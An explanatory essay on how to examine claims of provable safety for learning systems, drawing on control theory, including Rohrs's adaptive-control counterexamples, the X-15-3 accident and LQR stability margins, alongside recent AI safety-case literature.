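# How to scrutinize claims of provable safety for learning systems

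## What a safety guarantee for a learning system says

Engineers and AI researchers call a system provably safe when they have a mathematical proof, not just test results, that it will never do certain things. Such claims draw on two older disciplines, formal methods and control theory. Formal methods is the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which comes from that field, set the goal of AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically stated requirements. Control theory is the study of machines that regulate other machines by measuring them. Control engineers have published stability proofs for self-adjusting controllers since the 1960s.

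Learning complicates both traditions. Researchers could check seL4, an operating-system kernel, completely against its formal specification because conventional software runs on a fixed and known machine. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) pointed out that AI systems often act in environments that their designers only partly know. A system that keeps learning also changes after the proof is finished.

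A safety guarantee is a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, this system has this property", together with its proof. Most disputes over provable safety are about the assumptions, the system or the property rather than the logic of the proof.

### The parts of a guarantee

In formal methods, such theorems are written M ⊨ P, read "M satisfies P", where M is the system or a model of it and P is the property. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), practitioners often add E, for the environment, to make their assumptions about it explicit. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI use different names for much the same parts, with a world model for E, a specification for P and a verifier to check the proof.

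Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is a property of a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a property of the real machine in its real surroundings. By their rule, if the model has the property and the assumptions linking the model to the machine hold, then the machine has the property too. They also require every assumption to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it wrong, which rules out "the environment behaves reasonably". Each assumption must also be satisfiable, meaning that some situation could make it true.

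The same study surveyed 104 papers on machines that combine software with physical parts, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Of the assumptions, 53.8% were about the model and only 8.5% were about sensing and perception, although a controller can act only on sensor data. Many of the safety guarantees held only from declared starting states.

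Even which system the claim covers can be unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) which concluded that a Google DeepMind model was unable to scheme against its developers. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails around it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what lies inside the system's boundary, what counts as its environment and, most important for a learning system, how the system can change over the period the claim covers.

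Consider the claim "this learning thermostat is provably safe". Suppose the thermostat aims for 20 degrees and corrects any error in proportion to its size. With a gain of 2, the heater changes the room's temperature by 2 degrees per hour for each degree of error. The thermostat learns by adjusting this gain. One honest version of the claim follows.

| Part | Loose claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
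| System | "this thermostat" | The control rule with its learned gain, the heater and the temperature sensor |
| Environments | not stated | Rooms where the sensor reading lags the true temperature by a fixed time of at most 30 minutes |
| Assumptions | not stated | The heater's base output exactly replaces the heat the room loses; the heater follows every command at once; the learner keeps the gain between 1 and 2; before switch-on the temperature has stood still for half an hour, somewhere from 19 to 21 degrees |
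| Property | "safe" | The temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees at all later times |
| Quantifier | not stated | For every such room, every such start, and every course the gain may take between 1 and 2 |

The rewritten claim is a theorem, with a proof of a few lines below. It is far narrower than the sentence it replaces because it assumes that nobody opens a window.

If "every course the gain may take" in the last row were changed to "some course", the statement would mean only that a safe setting exists. It would not guarantee that the learner will find that setting, or that the room will stay safe in the meantime. If the manufacturer let the learner choose any gain between 1 and 10, the "some" version would still be true, because a gain of 1 would still be available, but the "every" version would be false. A reader who sees only "provably safe" cannot tell which version the manufacturer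 has proved.

The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on what the probability is taken over. A guarantee that holds "with probability 0.99 over rooms" allows one room in a hundred to overheat every day, while one that holds "with probability 0.99 on each day" allows every room to overheat occasionally.

Published safety claims for AI systems often fill in some of these rows and leave others empty. One template in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a system as safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources. This specifies the environment well but gives the property only as "safe".

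### Feedback, gain and margin

The thermostat is a simple example of why such claims can go wrong. The room is the plant, the thing under control, and the thermostat is the controller, the rule that turns measurements into commands. Together they form a feedback loop, in which each influences the other. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes how feedback can make a machine insensitive to disturbances and to variation in its own parts, but can also create oscillation or runaway behavior that neither the plant nor the controller would show alone.

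Let x be the error, which is the room's temperature minus 20, and let k be the gain. If the sensor had no lag, the loop's equation would be dx/dt = −k·x, and every error would shrink smoothly whatever the gain. With a lag of τ hours, the heater responds to an old reading, and the equation becomes dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ).

Suppose the room starts one degree too warm and the sensor lags by half an hour. At a gain of 2, the temperature falls to the target in half an hour, but the sensor still reads warm, so the heater keeps cooling the room. The temperature reaches half a degree below target after an hour, rises to about a quarter of a degree above, and then settles. At a gain of 5, it falls to 2 degrees below target after 42 minutes and then rises to 3.6 degrees above after about an hour and a half. At this gain, each correction comes so late that the next swing is larger.

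Control engineers analyze this by following a wave around the loop. Gain, in the general sense, is the factor by which a component scales a wave, and phase lag is how far the component delays it, in degrees of a full cycle. The room always adds 90 degrees of lag, because its temperature peaks a quarter of a cycle after the heating does. The sensor delay adds more lag for faster waves. A half-hour delay adds another 90 degrees to a wave that repeats every two hours, bringing the total to 180 degrees. The correction is then inverted, so it reinforces the error it should cancel. At k = 2 the wave returns at 64% of its former height and dies out, while at k = 5 it returns at 159% and grows. The boundary between dying out and growing is where k times τ equals π/2, or about 1.57.

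Tracing waves this way works for simple loops but can mislead. Åström and Murray give an example of a stable loop in which a wave comes back in step and twelve times larger. Showing that a loop is stable, meaning that all its signals stay bounded or settle, therefore requires a proper criterion and a proof.

Knowing that a loop is stable does not reveal how close it is to the edge. That distance is the margin, and engineers quote it in several currencies. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable; the phase margin is the extra lag it can absorb, in degrees; the delay margin is the extra lag in time. A delay leaves the size of a wave alone and eats only into the phase margin, as lecture slides from LTH (2018), the engineering faculty at Lund University, set out. For the thermostat at a gain of 2 the figures come to:

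| Sensor lag | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.1 | 61° | 32 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1.6 | 33° | 17 minutes |

Åström and Murray consider a gain margin of 2 to 5 and a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees reasonable, and LTH's rule of thumb is more than 2 and more than 45 degrees. The room with the shorter lag comfortably meets both standards. The other room's gain margin is too small under either, even though the theorem covers the two rooms equally. The one-degree limit fails at a lag of 45 minutes and stability fails at 47, so a margin for stability is not necessarily a margin for the property a user cares about.

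The temperature never gets farther from the target than it started, however the learner varies the gain within its range. To get farther, it would have to cross the target and keep going. It keeps going only while the delayed reading still shows it on the side it came from, which lasts at most half an hour. The gain is at most 2 degrees per hour for each degree of error, so in that half hour the temperature moves by no more than the largest earlier error.

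### Lyapunov functions

Few plants allow such a direct argument. The standard tool is the Lyapunov function, which Åström and Murray describe as an energy-like quantity. The designer looks for a number, computed from the state of the system, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. Similarly, a marble in a bowl cannot climb out if its energy cannot increase. If the number strictly falls everywhere except at the target, the system also converges to the target. Such a function serves as a certificate that anyone can check without repeating the laborious search that produced it. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, count thousands of adaptive control papers over three decades, and much of the effort in those papers went into constructing these functions.

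For the thermostat without sensor lag, V = x² works. Its rate of change is −2k·x², which is negative for any positive gain and any nonzero error. This completes the proof, which covers gains of 2, 5 or 5,000, whether fixed or changing.

Put the half-hour lag back and the rate of change becomes −2k times the present error times the error half an hour ago. Whenever those two have opposite signs, V rises. At a gain of 5 the room swings ever more widely, although nobody made a mistake in the proof. The proof concerned a room without a lag. (At a gain of 2, V also rises now and then while the loop stays stable. A Lyapunov function that fails shows only that the designer needs a different one.)

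Any safety proof connects a system to a model of that system, but does not show that the model matches the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) repeats this old observation from computer science and describes a framework in which an AI agent must supply a machine-checkable proof before each action. According to the paper, these proofs protect people only if two further conditions hold. The recorded state must remain a valid description of the world (fidelity), and any world that fits a compliant record must be safe (adequacy). For example, a record of a payment within budget does not establish that the seller added no fee.

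A single paper can describe both a full guarantee and a weaker one that rests partly on observation. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) aims to find sets of states that an AI-controlled machine can never leave, using a model of the machine that moves in discrete steps. For a machine that moves continuously, the full guarantee requires widening the set by the discretization error and then checking that the widened set contains no forbidden states. When the time step is small enough, the paper allows users to skip the widening on empirical grounds.

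### Soundness and vacuity

A method of checking safety is sound if it never declares something safe when it is unsafe under the stated model. A sound method can still reject something safe. The thermostat proof covers lags only up to 30 minutes, although the one-degree limit holds for lags up to 45, so an inspector relying on the proof would reject a safe room with a 40-minute lag. Ciliberto and colleagues accept the same kind of error. Their checker may refuse a harmless action because the model allows for situations that cannot occur in practice.

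A guarantee can be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to inform any decision. Suppose a guarantee limits the chance of overheating in any one hour to 0.001. Over a heating season of 5,000 hours, the hourly bounds add up to 5, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. *AI Harness* (2026) makes the general point for AI agents that a constant, positive chance of broken assumptions at each step gives no guarantee over an unlimited run. A theorem is also vacuous when no situation satisfies its assumptions, which the satisfiability requirement of Li and colleagues rules out.

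### Controllers that learn while they run

Adaptive control is the part of control theory closest to machine learning. It deals with systems that the designer does not fully know, using controllers that change their own parameters during operation. High-performance aircraft motivated the work in the 1950s, because no single fixed setting suited all their flight conditions. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field to that decade and to the MIT rule of 1958, which moved each parameter in whatever direction reduced the current error. The rule could become unstable when there was enough phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

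The design that followed, model reference adaptive control, has three parts. A reference model, which is a small simulation, computes how the plant should respond to each command. An error signal e is the difference between the real response and the ideal one. An update law changes each gain at a rate proportional to e times the signal that the gain multiplies.

The simplest case fits in a few lines. Let the plant obey dx/dt = a·x + u, where u is the controller's command and the designer does not know a. Let the reference model obey dm/dt = −m + r, where r is the response that the operator asks for. The controller applies u = −θ·x + r, the error is e = x − m, and the gain θ changes at the rate γ·e·x, where γ sets the speed of learning. If θ equaled a + 1, the plant would copy the reference model exactly. The designer cannot compute that ideal value, and does not need to. Take as the energy

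V = e² + (θ − ideal θ)²/γ.

The second term measures the remaining error in the gain. The rate of change of V includes two terms that contain this unknown error, but the update law has the form that makes them cancel, leaving −2e². V therefore never rises, so the tracking error and the gain both stay bounded, and for bounded commands the tracking error goes to zero. The gain may settle on a wrong value that happens to work for the commands received so far. Vernade and colleagues simulate a more elaborate version, in which the controller retunes itself and keeps following its reference after the plant's damping coefficient drops abruptly from 10 to 0.1.

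The cancellation depends on the plant having the assumed form. Some setting of the gains must make the plant match the reference model (the matching assumption), and nothing may delay or distort the signals. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) dates the first Lyapunov-based designs to 1966 and full stability proofs for the main discrete-time schemes, under ideal conditions, to the end of the 1970s. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) objected in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that those conditions left out unmodeled dynamics and persistent disturbances.

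An AI system that updates its parameters while acting is in much the same position. Its behavior shapes the data it receives, which shape its parameters and so its next behavior. Vernade and colleagues note that the adaptive update can be read as a form of online gradient descent, the same basic procedure that trains neural networks. Lessons about drifting gains and delayed errors therefore also apply to such systems.

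They do not carry over to a network whose developers freeze its weights after training. Annaswamy and Fradkov use a definition from the 1950s, under which an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters accordingly. A frozen network does neither, so it is a fixed controller with a very complicated formula. Its parameters cannot drift, although it can still form an unstable loop with its surroundings. Many deployed systems fall in between. A language model with fixed weights may write to a long-term memory that alters its later behavior, and a company may retrain a model every month on records of the model's use. Whether such a system adapts depends on where one draws its boundary and what period one considers, which is another reason for a claim to state both.

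### The questions, in order

Readers can examine a provable safety claim by asking six questions in order. The order matters because they can't measure a statement's margin until the statement is precise, or compare a deployed machine with a theorem until the theorem's assumptions are stated.

1. What exactly does the theorem establish, and about which system?
2. Which of its assumptions can someone check on the real machine?
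3. How much error in the model does the property survive?
4. Would a simpler design, perhaps one that does not learn, do as well?
5. Is the deployed system the one in the theorem?
6. If the guarantee includes a probability, what does that probability cover?

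## List the assumptions, as Rohrs did for adaptive control

The June 1980 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* published three proofs that adaptive controllers are globally stable, meaning stable from any starting point. Narendra, Lin and Valavani wrote one and Morse another, both for controllers that act continuously, and Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines wrote the third, for controllers that act at regular sampling times. Egardt had recently shown that several rival designs were versions of a single scheme, and he published a further stability analysis that September.

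Researchers then disputed whether any real machine met the assumptions of these proofs. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, studied seven classes of published algorithms and concluded in his thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), that engineers could not use any of them with confidence. Lena Valavani, one of his two thesis supervisors, had co-authored one of the 1980 proofs.

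### What the proofs assumed

Control engineers describe a plant by a ratio of two polynomials in s, where s stands for "the rate of change of". For example, the plant 2/(s + 1) relates its output y to its command u by dy/dt + y = 2u. The plant's poles are the roots of the denominator, and its zeros are the roots of the numerator. Its order is the number of poles, and its relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros. Each unit of relative degree delays very fast waves by another 90 degrees. In these terms, the proofs assumed the following.

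- **Relative degree.** The designer knows it exactly. For controllers that act at sampling times, the matching condition is that the plant's delay is a known whole number of sampling periods.
- **Order.** The designer knows an upper limit on the number of poles.
- **Sign of the gain.** The designer knows whether a larger command raises or lowers the output.
- **Stable zeros.** The controller tracks its reference perfectly by canceling the plant's zeros with poles of its own. If a zero is unstable, the pole that cancels it is unstable too, and the command grows without limit.
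- **No disturbance.** Only the command moves the output, and the sensor reads the output exactly.

Rohrs and colleagues attacked the assumptions about order, relative degree and disturbance. They argued that nobody can know a physical plant's true order, because every plant has fast behavior that no model includes. Relative degree describes how far a plant delays high-frequency signals, and models are least accurate about that delay. Disturbances are also hard to avoid, since even the hum of the mains supply counts as one.

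### Why the relative degree mattered so much

The short proof in the previous section worked because two terms containing the unknown gain error canceled. The general proofs do the same by dividing the loop into two blocks. The plant block, which is the plant under ideal gains, turns an error in the gains into a tracking error e. The update block, which is the learning rule, turns e back into a change in the gains.

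A block is passive if the product of its input and output, added up over time, never becomes negative. An electrical resistor is passive because it absorbs energy and cannot supply any. If both blocks in a loop are passive, an oscillation has no source of energy to make it grow.

The update block is always passive. Let w be the signal that a gain multiplies, and let I be the running total of w·e. The block's output is w·I. Multiplying this by the input e gives I·w·e, the rate of change of I²/2. The product's total over time is therefore I²/2, which cannot be negative.

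The plant block is passive only if waves of every frequency leave it less than 90 degrees out of step with how they entered. This is because the product of two waves φ degrees apart averages half the product of their amplitudes times cos φ, which is negative just beyond 90 degrees. Engineers call such a block positive real. The model 3/(s + 3) qualifies because its lag approaches 90 degrees without reaching it. A designer who knows the relative degree can make the plant block match a model of this kind. But if the plant has one more pole than the designer assumed, high-frequency waves lag by more than 90 degrees and the proof no longer applies.

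Passivity also does not depend on the size of the gains, so the proofs did not need to limit how large the learned gains could become. But in a loop that can delay a wave by 180 degrees, a large gain causes instability.

### The counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues chose a mild example. The plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

and the designer models only the first factor. The second factor settles about fifteen times faster, barely oscillates and passes slow signals unchanged. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The controller applies u = k·y + h·r, where r is the commanded output, k is the feedback gain and h is the command gain. If the plant really were 2/(s + 1), the values k = −1 and h = 1.5 would match the reference model exactly, since dy/dt = −y + 2(−y + 1.5r) = −3y + 3r.

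With the fast factor included, stability depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k.

A cubic s³ + as² + bs + c has only decaying solutions when a, b and c are positive and a·b is larger than c. Here a·b is 31 × 259 = 8,029, so 229 − 458k must stay below 8,029. The loop therefore becomes unstable when k falls below −17.03. At that limit, it oscillates at √259, or 16.1, radians per second. A controller fixed at k = −1, with no learning, has a gain margin of 17, far above the 2 to 5 that Åström and Murray consider reasonable, so it would have worked even if the engineer who designed it had ignored the fast factor.

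Learning can move k from −1 to −17. In the simulations the gains change at the rates dk/dt = −e·y and dh/dt = −e·r, where y is the measured output and e is the tracking error. Suppose e and y contain waves of the same frequency, with heights a and c, φ degrees apart. Their product averages ½·a·c·cos φ, which is usually not zero, and k moves by that amount every second for as long as the waves last, which is called parameter drift. Rohrs and colleagues proved that the update block has infinite gain, meaning that an error of fixed size can produce a change in the gains that grows without limit.

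In the simplest case, the commanded output is 0 and a constant disturbance of 3 is added to the plant's output. The plant's steady gain is 2, so the measured output settles at 3/(1 − 2k). The reference model's output is 0, so this is also the error, and k falls at the rate 9/(1 − 2k)². Starting from k = −0.65, as in the simulations, this gives (1 − 2k)³ = 12.2 + 54t, with t in seconds.

| Time | Feedback gain k | Error |
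|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.65 | 1.30 |
| 24 seconds | −5 | 0.27 |
| 171 seconds | −10 | 0.14 |
| 551 seconds | −15 | 0.10 |
| 798 seconds | −17.03 | 0.09 |

The error shrinks for thirteen minutes, until the controller becomes unstable, so someone who watched only the error would think the controller was improving.

### What the simulations found

Rohrs and colleagues published six runs of this kind in the final 1985 version of their article.

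| Commanded output | Disturbance | Time plotted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | 20 seconds | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | 20 seconds | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 seconds | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 seconds | Unstable |
| 0 | 3 | 1,120 seconds | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.1 sin 8t, with a less damped fast factor | 560 seconds | Unstable |

The runs at 16.1 radians per second failed quickly because the plant block delays that wave by 180 degrees, so the feedback reinforces it, and the update block amplifies it more strongly every second. When the command was at this frequency, the loop broke down while both gains were still well inside the range that a small-signal analysis had found stable. The limit of −17 therefore applies to a frozen gain, and a loop that is still learning can fail before reaching it. At 8 radians per second the delay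 is only 133 degrees, and the loop survived a slightly larger wave in the command.

A disturbance at 8 radians per second destabilized the system by making k drift, while the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation. In the last run the fast factor was 100/(s² + 8s + 100), for which the same test on the cubic puts the stability limit at about −4.4. The disturbance was one-fifth the size and k drifted more slowly, but it was much closer to the limit. None of the algorithms that Rohrs and colleagues tested with a constant command could prevent this drift, whatever the frequency of the disturbance.

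Reducing the disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure grows with the square of the reduction, so in the constant case a disturbance of 0.3 would take 22 hours to cause the failure that a disturbance of 3 causes in 13 minutes.

That relation exposes a mistake in the first published simulations. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths and remarked on how small they were. By the formula, its constant disturbance of 0.000003 would take about 25 million years to cause instability. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic pointed out errors in the simulations, and the later versions use disturbances of 0.5 and 3. The correction left the mechanism intact but refuted the claim that almost any disturbance causes rapid failure.

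The conclusion also became milder. In 1982 the group wrote that instability would set in with high probability. By 1985 they limited their conclusion to the algorithms as published, and accepted their use where engineers could switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

### Åström's reply

Karl Johan Åström, who had helped invent one of the criticized algorithms, accepted the simulations but thought the infinite-gain argument missed part of the problem. A constant command carries too little information to determine two gains. His explanation appears in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1983), and a commentary printed with the 1985 article summarizes it.

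In the example, with a constant command, the output settles at the right value whenever h = 0.5 − k. The (k, h) pairs (−1, 1.5), (−5, 5.5) and (−16, 16.5) all satisfy this equation, so nothing in the data favors the first. Any small disturbance can then push the gains along this line toward instability.

Engineers call a signal persistently exciting of order n if it varies enough to determine n parameters. A constant has order one and a single sine wave has order two, so only one pair of gains fits when the command is a sine wave. Åström found that the fast factor then causes no difficulty if the wave is slow enough, and large enough to outweigh fast inputs and noise.

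Rohrs and colleagues had already answered part of this. The commands that destabilized their loops, a constant plus a sine wave, counted as sufficiently exciting by the usual definition. The excitation must also be at low frequency. Even then, the loop may tolerate extremely little unmodeled behavior, a weakness that even fixed optimal controllers such as LQG can share. Continued excitation also keeps the plant moving when its user would prefer it to stay still.

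For cases where nobody can choose the command, Åström recommended monitoring its excitation, and either adding small test signals or switching off the learning when the excitation is too low. Several practical adaptive systems already did so, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". This is a good defense of those systems, but it also means that the 1980 theorems did not cover them, because the engineers had added protections that were not in the proofs. The two sides soon published a joint result, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

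Lack of excitation also explains bursting, in which a controller runs quietly for a long time, suddenly oscillates, and then recovers. During the quiet period, the gains drift until the loop becomes unstable. The oscillation then supplies the missing information, and the gains return to sensible values. Brian Anderson's 2005 review, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution*, discusses bursting alongside Rohrs's example.

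### Repairs and what they give up

Other researchers changed the update law. Four of these repairs became standard, and the table below compares them on the run with the constant disturbance. Each is set to stop k at −2.5, where the remaining error is 0.5. The last column gives the value k moves toward if the disturbance is ten times larger than the designer expected.

| Repair | Rule | Setting | Value of k if the disturbance is 30 |
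|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Stop learning while the error is below a threshold | Threshold of 0.5 | −29.5 (unstable) |
| Sigma-modification | Pull each gain toward zero at a rate σ times its size | σ = 0.1 | −12.8 |
| e-modification | As above, with the pull also proportional to the size of the error | 0.2 times the error | −8.4 |
| Projection | Never let the gain leave a preset range | Lower limit of −2.5 | −2.5 |

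A dead zone leaves small errors uncorrected, and it protects only against disturbances up to the size the designer assumed when setting the threshold. Sigma-modification depends less on knowing that size, but it pulls good gains toward zero even when there is no disturbance, until the tracking error returns. E-modification reduces this problem by weakening the pull as the error shrinks.

Projection looks best in the table because it assumes the designer already knows a range that contains a good gain and is safe throughout. Here, that means knowing that the limit is near −17, which depends on the fast factor the designer left out. The thermostat in the previous section also used projection, since its learner kept the gain between 1 and 2.

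In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, NASA researcher Nguyen writes that all of these methods trade exact tracking for bounded errors. Nguyen adds that they reduce the problems of drift and unmodeled dynamics but do not remove them when the designer does not fully know what the model leaves out. The paper also constructs a disturbance that fades to zero but still drives the gain of an unrepaired controller toward minus infinity.

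Newer repairs include L1 adaptive control and Nguyen's method, which adds a different kind of pull with an adjustable strength. Nguyen applied it to Rohrs's plant and calculated that a strength of 0.426 gives a phase margin of 45 degrees when learning is very fast. At that strength, the output settles about 10% too low for a constant command. The calculation is exact and shows that a good setting exists, but it uses the full cubic polynomial, including the fast factor. A designer who did not know about that factor could not have computed the setting this way.

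A monitor can catch some failures while the system is running. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, repeated the run with the 0.5 sin 8t disturbance, this time with a second algorithm supervising the first. The supervisor measures the recent size of the plant's inputs and outputs. If this measure does not shrink as required, the supervisor disqualifies the current gains and switches to others from a fixed list. In the simulation, it found a stable controller after two switches.

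This supervisor has a stability proof with much weaker assumptions. Its list of controllers must include at least one that stabilizes the plant, the disturbances must have an upper limit, though it need not be known, and the plant's internal state must show up in its output. However, a bad controller stays in use until the supervisor has detected enough of its effects. Rosa and colleagues warn that the swings in the meantime may be too large for practical use.

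### The crash of the X-15-3

Accounts of adaptive control often mention Rohrs's example together with a fatal accident. On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams died when the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up during its descent. It was the only X-15 with the MH-96, an adaptive flight controller. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace flight accident in which a crew died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

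The MH-96 adaptive controller raised its gains until it detected the first signs of oscillation, then lowered them. This kept the aircraft responsive at every speed and altitude, and pilots generally rated it at least as highly as the other two X-15s. The design also kept the gains close to the point of instability. The controller had no stability proof, so the crash is not an example of a proof failing.

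Investigators disagree about how much the controller contributed. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing an electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin and oscillated, much as the real one did, but the simulation did not reproduce the pilot's excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. This shows that such a loss would have been enough to cause a similar crash, but the 80% figure was assumed rather than measured.

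Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give more weight to the equipment and the people. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Nobody had tested the probe for such conditions. The telemetry became erratic and the pilot reported malfunction lights, but ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft went into a spin about three minutes later. Adams recovered after half a minute. The MH-96 only then began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

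On this account, the electrical fault started the accident and the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues think that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it, and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation. Their sequence of events is better supported than the simulated one because it rests on the flight's telemetry and radio record.

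Engineers had known about the oscillation and considered it harmless by itself. As Orr told NASA (2015), it caused an accident because it coincided with other failures.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a replacement controller with a stability proof, and it completed the simulated flight despite the 80% loss. They concluded that all of the program's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That goes well beyond their evidence. The proof assumes known limits on how far the control surfaces can move and models the fault as a loss of effectiveness, the same fault they simulated. It does not cover misleading instruments or a ground crew that misses the warnings. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more careful in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, where they describe how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics "might have led" to the crash.

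### Sort the assumptions, then relax them

A reader can examine another guarantee the same way by listing every assumption in its theorem, including those stated only in the notation. The assumptions then fall into three groups: those that someone can check beforehand, those that someone can monitor while the system runs, and those that nobody can check. For adaptive control, the groups are as follows.

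| Assumption | Group | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of the plant's gain | Beforehand | Raise the command and see which way the output moves |
| Stable zeros | Beforehand, for the frequencies tested | Measure the plant's response; an output that first moves the wrong way is a warning |
| A command varied enough to determine the gains | In use | Measure the excitation and stop learning when it is low |
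| Disturbances below a stated size | In use | Compare the output with the model's prediction |
| Gains within a stated range | In use | Record the gains and set an alarm |
| The exact relative degree and a limit on the order | Uncheckable | Every test stops at some frequency, and real plants have faster behavior beyond it |

A reviewer should make a different request for each group of assumptions. For an assumption that someone can check beforehand, the reviewer should ask for the test record. The assumption about the X-15's probe belonged in this group, but no test record existed.

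If an assumption needs monitoring, a reviewer needs to know what would raise the alarm, how much time would remain after it, and what would take over. In Rohrs's example with a constant disturbance, about four minutes pass between k reaching −15 and failure, but an alarm on the tracking error would never sound because the error keeps falling. The X-15's ground crew received warnings within two minutes of launch but had no rule requiring them to act.

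A guarantee that rests on an uncheckable assumption can still have value, but researchers should replace the assumption with a weaker one that someone can test. For example, instead of assuming an exact relative degree, they could assume that the unmodeled part adds no more than a stated lag below a stated frequency. The assumption of an exact relative degree is falsifiable, as Li and colleagues require, but it is false for physical plants.

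The next step is to relax the assumptions one at a time, making each false by a realistic amount while keeping the others true, and to work out or simulate what happens. In the example with a commanded output of 0, the output still converges to zero when only the fast factor is added, as an analysis by Petros Ioannou showed. When only the constant disturbance of 3 is added, the gain drifts forever and reaches about −600 after a year, which already breaks the guarantee that every signal stays bounded. The output remains well behaved, however, because the plant 2/(s + 1) is stable under any negative feedback gain.

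With both changes together, the loop fails in 13 minutes. Relaxing the assumptions one at a time would have missed this, just as engineers misjudged the X-15's oscillation by considering it alone. After the single tests, an examiner should therefore test pairs, starting with those in which the failure of one assumption makes a quantity grow and the other assumption limits that quantity. Five assumptions form only ten pairs, so the examiner can test them all for a theorem of this size.

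## Measure how much error the guarantee survives

Some assumptions of a safety proof are always slightly false on a real machine, so a reader needs to know how false they can become before the property fails. Academic control theorists largely neglected this question in the 1960s, when they developed methods for computing the optimal controller for a given model. The neglect became obvious when engineers tried those methods on realistic problems. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, recall that in a simulation of moderately rough seas, an optimal controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly. A similar design for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. The theory guaranteed that each controller was stable and optimal for its model, but gave no bound on the model error the controller could tolerate.

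### A regulator that sees the whole state

The state of a plant is the set of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the plant does next. For a car on a straight road, these are its position and speed. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) measures the whole state, multiplies each number by a fixed gain and adds the results to get the command. The designer chooses a penalty made of squared errors and squared commands, then solves a standard equation for the gains that minimize it.

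The method also produces large margins, although the cost function does not include them. In 1975, P. K. Wong proved that the loop stays stable if the gain in each command channel falls by half or rises without limit. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the result to phase errors of up to 60 degrees. Both results hold even when several channels change at once.

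For a loop with one command, the reason is geometric. Let L be the factor by which the loop multiplies a wave on each trip around, written as a complex number that records both size and lag. The loop is on the edge of instability when L equals −1. With an LQR, L is always at least 1 away from that point, so it cannot lie between −2 and 0 on the real axis. Raising the gain therefore cannot bring L to −1, and lowering the gain can do so only if it is cut by at least half. When L has size 1, the points 0, −1 and L form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third side at least as long. The angle at 0, which is the change in lag needed to bring L to −1, is therefore at least 60 degrees.

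The theorem requires that the cost contain no products of states and commands, as Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Control System Design*, and that the controller act continuously. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an LQR with a command weight of 0.0001 that acts at regular sampling times and becomes unstable when the gain rises by 2%. A digital controller does not automatically get the continuous controller's margins, though fast sampling brings its margins closer to them.

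### Doyle's example

Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so designers add an estimator, usually a Kalman filter. The filter runs a copy of the model alongside the plant, gives it the same commands, and corrects it in proportion to the difference between predicted and actual measurements. An LQR that acts on these estimates is called an LQG regulator, where the G stands for Gaussian noise. If the model is exact, the combination is stable and has the lowest average cost of any controller that uses the same measurements.

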